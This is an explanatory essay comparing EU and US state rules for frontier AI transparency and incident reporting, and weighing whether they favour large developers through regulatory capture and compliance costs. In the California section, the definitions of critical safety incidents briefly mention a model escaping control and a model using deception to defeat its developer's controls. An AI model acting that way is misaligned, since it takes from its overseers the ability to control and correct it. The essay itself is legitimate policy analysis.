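# Do AI transparency and reporting rules protect the largest developers?

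## What the rules require and which developers they cover

AI transparency and reporting rules are laws and codes that require developers of powerful AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted some since 2024. Critics argue that the rules protect the large companies legislators wanted to watch, because those companies can absorb the cost of complying and small developers cannot. President Trump made a related argument in an executive order against state AI laws, saying that fifty different regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management. Defenders answer that the rules bind only a handful of companies, all of which can easily afford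 to comply. Others think that large developers gain most by keeping the rules weak.

All sides are arguing about regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns public policy to private advantage, against the public interest. Capture by strict rules occurs when large firms gain from demanding rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Capture by weak rules occurs when large firms gain by preventing, weakening or disabling rules that would bind them. A large developer that endorses a mild disclosure law may hope to burden its rivals or to head off a harsher law, and the endorsement alone does not show which.

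The argument uses three terms from economics. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, here one of the few leading AI developers. A barrier to entry is a cost that a new competitor must bear before it can compete. A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the firm's size, such as legal fees for a first safety policy. If those fees came to $1 million (an invented figure), they would equal 10% of revenue for a firm earning $10 million a year and 0.01% for a firm earning $10 billion. Whether AI rules have a similar effect depends first on what they require and which developers they cover.

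### The European Union

The EU AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that has been in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The chapter's duties fall on the "provider", the company that places the model on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

Article 53 applies to every such provider. The European Commission's official text of *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. The provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved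 their works. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers.

Article 53 has no revenue test, so a ten-person company with a general-purpose model has the same four duties as the largest developer. The main exemption is for open-source releases. A provider that publishes its model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), architecture and usage information under a free licence is exempt from the two documentation duties, but still owes the copyright policy and the training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, companies that only adapt someone else's model do not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations.

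Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on factors such as their measured capabilities or number of users. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Because these duties go well beyond disclosure, a provider that accurately described a grave risk but did nothing to reduce it would be in breach.

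The Code of Practice translates these broad phrases into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply whether or not a provider signs. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply. Under Article 55, a provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The need to construct that case is presumably a reason why, by the Commission's account, most of the relevant providers have signed. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page directs providers of systemic-risk models to the chapter on safety and security. Under the Commission's guidance on signing, a developer with no systemic-risk model may choose to sign that chapter too.

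Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a systemic-risk model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, instead of only without "undue delay". The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. After the first report, the provider must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

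The duties on model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In its note on its *enforcement powers*, the Commission describes talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

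The European Commission's official text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. A provider with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of it. The Commission must consider proportionality and commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine, but Article 101 has no lower maximum for small providers.

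In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or medical devices. Their rules now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The firm's list of changes includes simpler paperwork and milder penalties for small and medium-sized companies, but it shows no change to the duties of model providers. The official text of Article 53, consolidated on the day the Omnibus took effect, also shows no amendment. For the largest developers, the Omnibus mostly tightened supervision. The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as CADE reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on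 AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's current law, SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of what The Stanford Review, in *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, calls its "far-reaching provisions". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

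SB 53 has two tiers of developers, and much of the dispute about small firms concerns the difference between them. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. This total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other modifications. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small frontier developer controlled by a high-revenue parent company falls in the upper tier.

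The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires fairly little of a frontier developer below the revenue threshold. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The report would fit on a page or two, and a developer that already publishes a "model card" with the same facts has complied. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. It also may not punish or silence employees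 responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law.

A large frontier developer must do all of that and more. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must also run a channel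 for employees to raise concerns anonymously, and give monthly updates to the employee who raised one.

California's law requires a large developer to follow a safety framework in which it chooses its own thresholds and precautions. Failing to comply with that framework is a violation, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law made an existing practice mandatory. A company whose annual revenue passes $500 million for the first time may have to develop a framework from scratch.

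The events that trigger a report, called critical safety incidents, are rare by design, and a small frontier developer could easily go years without one. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model also counts if death or bodily injury results. The only kind that requires no actual harm is a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test built to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

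Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but does not face that fine. It can still face private lawsuits if it retaliates against a whistleblower. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that models from such companies might need legislation later. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

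### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law, but its final version closely resembles SB 53. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million, again for large frontier developers only.

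The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, its list of subjects for the safety framework, and the seven items in its basic transparency report. It requires faster incident reporting than California does. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A small developer therefore needs someone who can make that judgement at short notice. The reporting deadline is the only requirement that is noticeably stricter for smaller frontier developers in New York than in California.

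Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. In it, a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Developers must renew the statement at least every two years, and a developer without one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. They must also pay "pro rata" shares of the running costs of the new office in the Department of Financial Services that supervises them. The statute does not specify the basis for those shares. If the department divides the costs equally, the charge will be proportionally heavier for a developer that has only just passed $500 million. The office can also write more rules, including new reporting duties, so the burden in New York could grow without a new vote of the legislature. Universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research.

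Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an outside audit. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between the auditor and the developer and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

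The audit checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require. It does not certify that a model is safe, and a developer with a modest framework could pass by following it. The audit is still probably the most expensive requirement in the three state laws, because it recurs every year and needs auditors with rare expertise.

The Illinois law is otherwise similar to its predecessors. All frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every year and share the cost of administration. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the anonymous internal reporting channel as an advance on California's law, but that law, SB 53, already requires one with the same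 monthly updates. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

In Illinois, the requirements for incident reports and disclosure statements begin in 2027, and the requirement for a safety framework begins in 2028. The Act gives no separate date for transparency reports. In *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), published before the bill was signed, McDermott, another law firm, read the bill as delaying the reports until 2028 as well. That reading makes sense for the risk summaries, which draw on the framework, but is less obvious for the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish.

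### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. "Large" means a large frontier developer. The American penalties are the maximum for each violation of the main duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Main documents | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Any general-purpose AI model on the EU market | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | None | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
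| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Systemic-risk model: presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Records of evaluations and incidents; under the Code, a Model Report before release | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | None required by Article 55; the Commission may evaluate the model | As for Article 53 | As for Article 53 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; large: revenue above $500 million | All: transparency report. Large: safety framework and risk summaries | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | None | $1 million (large only) | January 1, 2026 |
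| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California; large also file a disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million (large only) | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York; large also publish audit reports | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yearly (large only) | $1 million, then $3 million (large only) | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

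EU and US state rules can treat the same developer very differently. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of €300 million and no rich affiliate trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in both California and the EU. In California, it must publish the seven basic facts and report any catastrophe, but it faces no civil penalty for failing to do either. In the EU, it must meet all of Articles 53 and 55 or face a fine of up to €15 million, which is 5% of its revenue. If it had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no obligations under the state laws but the same obligations in the EU. If any of these rules burden smaller developers, the EU's are the most likely to.

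The largest developers also face higher penalties in the EU than in the three states. A developer with revenue of $20 billion risks up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million for a first violation in any of the states. There are separate disputes over whether 10^26 FLOP and $500 million are the right thresholds and over who pressed for the milder terms.

The state laws also differ in ways that lend some support to the complaint about a patchwork. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, says the laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, treats New York's version as one more "unique state standard". Both descriptions fit, because the laws share definitions but impose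 separate obligations. A developer can work out once whether the laws cover it, and a report that meets New York's deadline will generally meet California's. It must still file with separate agencies, and large developers must pay two of them.

California and New York may let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole Act, but the federal standard must also require independent audits.

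A federal law could also displace the state laws altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption. The US government's stated goal is a framework that would do this, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

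## The argument that reporting rules shield large developers

The suspicion that regulation protects the companies it regulates is much older than AI. The economist George Stigler gave its best-known statement in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. The article has become closely identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it. Critics of AI reporting rules combine Stigler's theory with later work on how firms raise their rivals' costs and how businesses benefit from sincere campaigners.

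### Why an industry would want regulation

Stigler started from the government's power to coerce, which even the mightiest company lacks. An industry can try to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or fix prices. Cash subsidies attract new firms that want a share, which is how Stigler explained why American oil refiners preferred a quota on imported oil. The quota cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry.

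Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline industry, had not let a single new trunk line start since 1938. He also examined the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Across 48 states, the limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. Lobbying by farmers and railways could explain this pattern, but states may also have set tighter limits to protect weak roads, which would explain the link with road quality. Fifty years after Stigler's article, an essay in ProMarket concluded that he "overclaims".

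The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a more cautious version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may do some good for health or safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that new drugs are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the cost far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Critics of AI rules can make their case with this version, without showing that large developers wrote the rules or that the rules are useless.

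Most of Stigler's examples of control over entry are licences or quotas. A regulator can refuse a company a licence however much it is willing to pay, but AI reporting rules give no one that power. They can keep a company out only by making entry more expensive, so anyone making the argument has to explain how a cost that all developers bear can help some of them.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argue that a dominant firm can gain by making its rivals' costs rise. They compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing loses money immediately, and the later profit may never come. A rival whose costs rise, however, quickly cuts its output, and the large firm can then raise its price or take more of the market even if the rival survives. Salop and Scheffman also observe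 that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They mention an industry-wide wage agreement that, in Oliver Williamson's analysis, raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for dominant firms that relied on machinery.

Their model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small competitors. It is enough for the strategy to pay that it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. For small changes, and with the dominant firm's output held constant, their demand equation implies that the price rises by

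Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers cut purchases and the fringe expands output when the price rises. Suppose σ is 60%, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The denominator is then 2.25, so a rule that adds €9 to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by €4. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than €4.

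Reporting rules do not fit this model exactly. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the classic theory concerned variable costs, which grow with output. The cost of writing a safety framework is mostly fixed. Fixed costs leave marginal cost unchanged, so a rival that stays in the market has no direct reason to produce less or charge more. The rule helps an incumbent mainly if it drives a competitor out or discourages one from entering. The case against AI reporting rules depends largely on these two effects, both of which Salop and Scheffman allow for.

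### Sincere advocates and interested firms

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a company might get a law that hurts its competitors, though it would probably fail if it asked for one openly. Bruce Yandle wrote the paper while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

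Yandle's explanation takes its name from two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to get a ban passed, but the Baptists had a moral case. In this theory, the campaigners can be entirely sincere and need not know that anyone else is profiting.

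Yandle also argued that regulators try to minimise their own costs. He said they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules are easier to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness". Uniform rules are also the most likely to impose a fixed cost that burdens small firms more than large ones.

The theory is easy to apply after the fact because almost any rule benefits some company. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle noted that scholars had used it to explain subjects as diverse as antitrust and NAFTA. Finding a company that gains from a law does not show that its support was decisive, or that the campaigners were wrong about the danger.

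### When a compliance cost keeps an entrant out

The part of the argument that concerns entry can be stated precisely. Suppose that a company is deciding whether to develop a model. Let P be the profit it expects to make from the model, before subtracting the cost of building it or of complying with the rule. Let K be the cost of building the model and F the cost of complying. Without the rule, the company enters if P is at least K. With the rule, it enters only if

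P ≥ K + F

The rule therefore deters only companies whose P is at least K but less than K + F. Companies with a lower P would have stayed out anyway, and those with a higher P still enter but earn F less.

The share of entrants that the rule deters depends heavily on the size of K. Suppose F is €1 million, K is €5 million, and the expected profits of possible entrants are spread evenly between zero and €25 million. The rule deters the companies that expect between €5 million and €6 million, which is one in 20 of those that would otherwise have entered. If K is instead €500 million and expected profits are spread evenly up to €2.5 billion, the same F deters one in 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule could matter a lot to makers of cheap models and hardly at all to makers of very expensive ones.

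Critics usually compare F with revenue instead. If F is €1 million a year, it takes 0.01% of revenue from an incumbent that earns €10 billion and 5% from a company that earns €20 million. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but whether it survives depends on how much money it has left after its other costs. If it has €4 million a year left, it can pay F and stay in business, but if it has €500,000 left, it will need new investment or have to close.

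The incumbent also pays €1 million, so it gains only if higher prices or a larger market share bring it more than that in extra profit. If half of each extra euro of sales is profit, it needs just over €2 million in sales that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. This is about 0.02% of its revenue, and deterring one serious competitor could easily be worth more. But if no possible entrant has a P between K and K + F, and no existing rival is close to failure, the incumbent pays €1 million and gains nothing.

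### How critics apply the argument to AI

Early versions of the argument targeted stricter proposals than the laws now in force. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an AI research and teaching group, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that stringent licensing of AI models would concentrate power. The Heritage Foundation argued in *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) that SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, would crush open-source challengers. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025) applied the remark to the whole AI safety debate in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect*, a short essay for an investment firm.

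Unlike a licensing system, a duty to publish documents would not give the state control over entry in the sense that Stigler described, so the argument is somewhat weaker when critics apply it to disclosure.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied Yandle's theory to AI in the most detail. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and accepts that many of them are sincere. Because legislators know little about a new technology, advocates who meet them repeatedly can influence which dangers they worry about. Legislators then need technical help to write the rules, and the companies have the expertise. A company that provides this help could define the legal categories of developer so that the costs fall on others.

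R Street adds that large companies have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market are not organised at all. But Stigler found that small firms tend to have more political influence than their market share would give them. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The revenue thresholds in the American AI laws seem to favour smaller firms in a similar way. R Street is right that companies that do not yet exist cannot lobby, but venture capital firms that hope to fund them can.

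R Street suggests that incumbents may support regulation either to get ahead of harsher laws or to protect themselves from competition, which it believes is intense. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that the technological lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Only the second motive fits the claim that incumbents seek strict rules to keep out competitors. R Street would rather leave governance to private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standards organisations. Private governance could also create fixed costs if insurers or customers insisted on a standard that small developers could not afford to meet.

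The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the case on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech", meaning start-ups, entrepreneurs and open-source developers. It invests in start-ups, so it has an obvious interest. Two of its staff say in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) that a large company may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while a small one often lacks even a general counsel or a head of policy. A start-up must therefore take money and people away from its product to comply. A fixed cost can hurt a company in this way even after it enters the market. If the start-up cannot raise more capital, €1 million spent on compliance is €1 million less for research or computing power.

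Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that small developers cannot easily pass the cost of compliance on to customers. Many AI products have a free version, so there may be no price to raise. Where there is a price, a large company can hold it steady and cover the cost from its other businesses, while a start-up must either absorb the cost or lose customers. They cite a study of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as evidence that such rules favour incumbents.

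Their examples fit the laws at issue here less well. Two of the three, California's bill AB 1018 and a Colorado law, concern discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk or incident reporting. The third is New York's RAISE Act, which they discussed in September 2025, before the governor signed it and while its terms were stricter. They claim that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply under the state proposals of the time, but they also say the RAISE bill had a threshold based on the cost of training a model.

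Some academics have reached similar conclusions. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Thomas Metcalf (2025) defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. Metcalf describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. The warning is about AI safety regulation in general, and the paper came out in August 2025, nearly two months before California enacted SB 53, so it is not a finding about that law or its successors.

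Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Metcalf for three features that make an industry easy to capture: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and companies that know much more than their regulators. Dickinson, a law professor, adds that dominant companies often present their own internal practices as "best practices" and promote them as the legal standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to meet it. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites an observation by Adam Thierer, one of the institute's analysts, that AI incumbents often write the rules they face.

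SB 53 fits part of Dickinson's description because it required safety frameworks that the major developers already published. The extra cost to those companies was probably small, as with Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless product standard. But most potential entrants are far below the revenue threshold, so the framework requirement does not apply to them.

Dickinson's main historical example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed to pass it to head off a ballot initiative, and relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened its requirements. Dickinson says that large firms were still better able than small ones to absorb the cost. The softer requirements are an example of capture through weak rules, so only the uneven cost, the other kind of capture, supports the claim that demanding rules protect large firms. Dickinson also grants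 that the law expanded users' rights and that all this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

### Costs beyond the paperwork

Supporters of this argument say that the burden of complying with reporting rules includes legal uncertainty, differing state laws, exposed trade secrets and delay, as well as the hours needed to fill in a form. The argument would be weak if those hours were the only burden.

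A company that is unsure whether a law covers it may have to pay for advice, even if the law turns out not to. The Heritage Foundation objected that an early version of SB 1047 covered models below the computing threshold if they performed similarly to models above it. A small developer could not easily have known whether its model was covered. The legislature removed that test, and the state laws that followed use figures for computing power and revenue, which are easier to check. Uncertainty about what the duties mean can still add to F. If a company in the EU sees a 5% chance of a €15 million fine, its expected cost rises by €750,000, before any legal fees.

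Critics of differing state laws object that a company has to do the same work several times. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that incumbents with large legal departments can navigate a "byzantine maze" of state rules that would shut out start-ups with little capital. It suggests that this may be why Anthropic has called for regulation, a suspicion White House adviser David Sacks shares. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a developer cannot easily avoid a state's rules by leaving, because it cannot guarantee that no one there will use its model. They consider keeping an open-source model out of a state impossible, because users can copy and adapt it freely.

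Differences between state laws cost a developer less when it can reuse work across states. Suppose the shared work costs €600,000 and each state adds €100,000. Complying in three states would cost €900,000, and complying in fifty would cost €5.6 million. If every state required entirely separate work at €600,000, complying in fifty would cost €30 million. California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions, so their laws are closer to the cheaper case. The cost could rise quickly if other states wrote their own definitions.

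Disclosure may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer tests its models or where it gets its training data. This may not help incumbents, who usually have more secrets to lose and whose methods a start-up might copy. The danger is greatest for a small company whose only advantage is one unusual technique. The seven basic facts that the state laws require of smaller frontier developers would reveal very little. The EU's public summary of training content is more likely to be a problem, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one.

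Delay can cost more than preparing the documents. Stigler cited a study that found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5% to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. A start-up that spends €2 million a month and releases its model three months late loses €6 million, plus any missed sales. However, none of the AI rules compared above requires official approval before a model's release, so the only delay should be the time it takes to prepare the documents. That could still be significant for a small provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU.

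Perault and Ramaswamy thought the worst outcome for a small developer would be a ban on releasing its model. They feared that New York could block an open-source model from another state if someone argued that its use in New York created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A ban would be a much more serious barrier than paperwork, since no amount of spending on compliance would guarantee a release. But they were responding to the bill as the legislature first passed it. The final law follows California's approach, in which developers choose and publish their own risk thresholds.

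### What the argument needs to be true

F deters companies that might really enter only if it is large relative to K and to the capital they can raise, so a figure that sounds large may deter no one. Making this comparison requires measured costs, which none of these theories provides.

The rule must also apply to those companies. The three American state laws ask little of developers below the revenue threshold and nothing of those below the computing threshold. Critics can reply that investors consider F over a company's whole life, including the heavier duties that come with success. Investors may also expect stricter rules, especially in New York, where the new office can add reporting duties on its own. Both concerns are reasonable, but the second is about what the rules may become, and a cost that arrives only after a company earns $500 million a year should not deter many founders.

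Finally, the argument requires that new companies could enter the market without the rule. If only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model, there may be no competitor for a reporting rule to keep out. The critics disagree about this. R Street describes the market as open to challengers, while Perault and Ramaswamy say that the costs of data, computing power and talent already create high barriers. Both could be right about different parts of the market. Perault and Ramaswamy note that developers increasingly build on other companies' models, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This makes K much smaller without reducing F.

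The argument is therefore most plausible for small companies that sell inexpensive general-purpose models in the EU, where Article 53 has no revenue test. It is weaker for a start-up that wants to train a frontier model in California. Such a company would need enormous capital even without SB 53, and its light duties under that law would add very little to the cost.

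## The argument that disclosure rules with size limits do not shield them

Defenders of the state laws generally accept that a fixed compliance cost is harder on a small company than on a large one, but they deny that these laws cost small companies a lot. Much of their case comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested from experts after he vetoed SB 1047. The report took no position on any bill, but it favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, and obligations that match the risk and a company's capacity to comply. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on its recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025.

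### Heavy duties for companies that are already large

In a statement included in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, Wiener said that the bill "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave the same reason for the bill's two tiers of developers. The committee had added a revenue test that July to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and amendments in September raised the threshold fivefold to its present level. For a start-up that trains a frontier model, F, the cost of complying, is therefore little more than the cost of writing a short report and being ready to report an incident. This defence applies only to the state laws, because Article 53 of the EU AI Act has no size limit.

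Bommasani and colleagues gave size limits only qualified support. They thought an exemption for small businesses might be appropriate if legislators wanted to encourage start-ups, which "may lack the personnel to comply". But they cautioned against general tests of company size, because small developers can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Such tests could also cover a large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by also requiring a company to pass the computing threshold, but it does not avoid the first.

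The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited this warning when they asked legislators to regulate models by risk rather than developer size. Their proposal would treat equally dangerous models more consistently, but it would also give small developers the full set of duties, which critics of the laws say would protect incumbents.

Small companies may face similar demands even if the law exempts them. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, risk assessments and transparency reports may come to be expected of companies that sell to large customers, raise money or seek a buyer. For example, a bank could refuse to buy from an AI start-up that had no safety framework. Some venture capital investors worry that these expectations could raise costs for the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign of long-term stability. Defenders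 of the law can reply that a customer, unlike a statute, can adjust its demands to the product. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model can also pass on that developer's documents. Brookings gives no figures for the indirect costs, so it is hard to tell how much they reduce the exemption's value.

Legislators could also extend the duties later. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that OpenAI had warned them against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, looked like a simple requirement but led to long legal battles over construction. The comparison is imperfect, because private groups can sue under CEQA, while only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's disclosure duties. But the legislature said that smaller companies' models might need further legislation.

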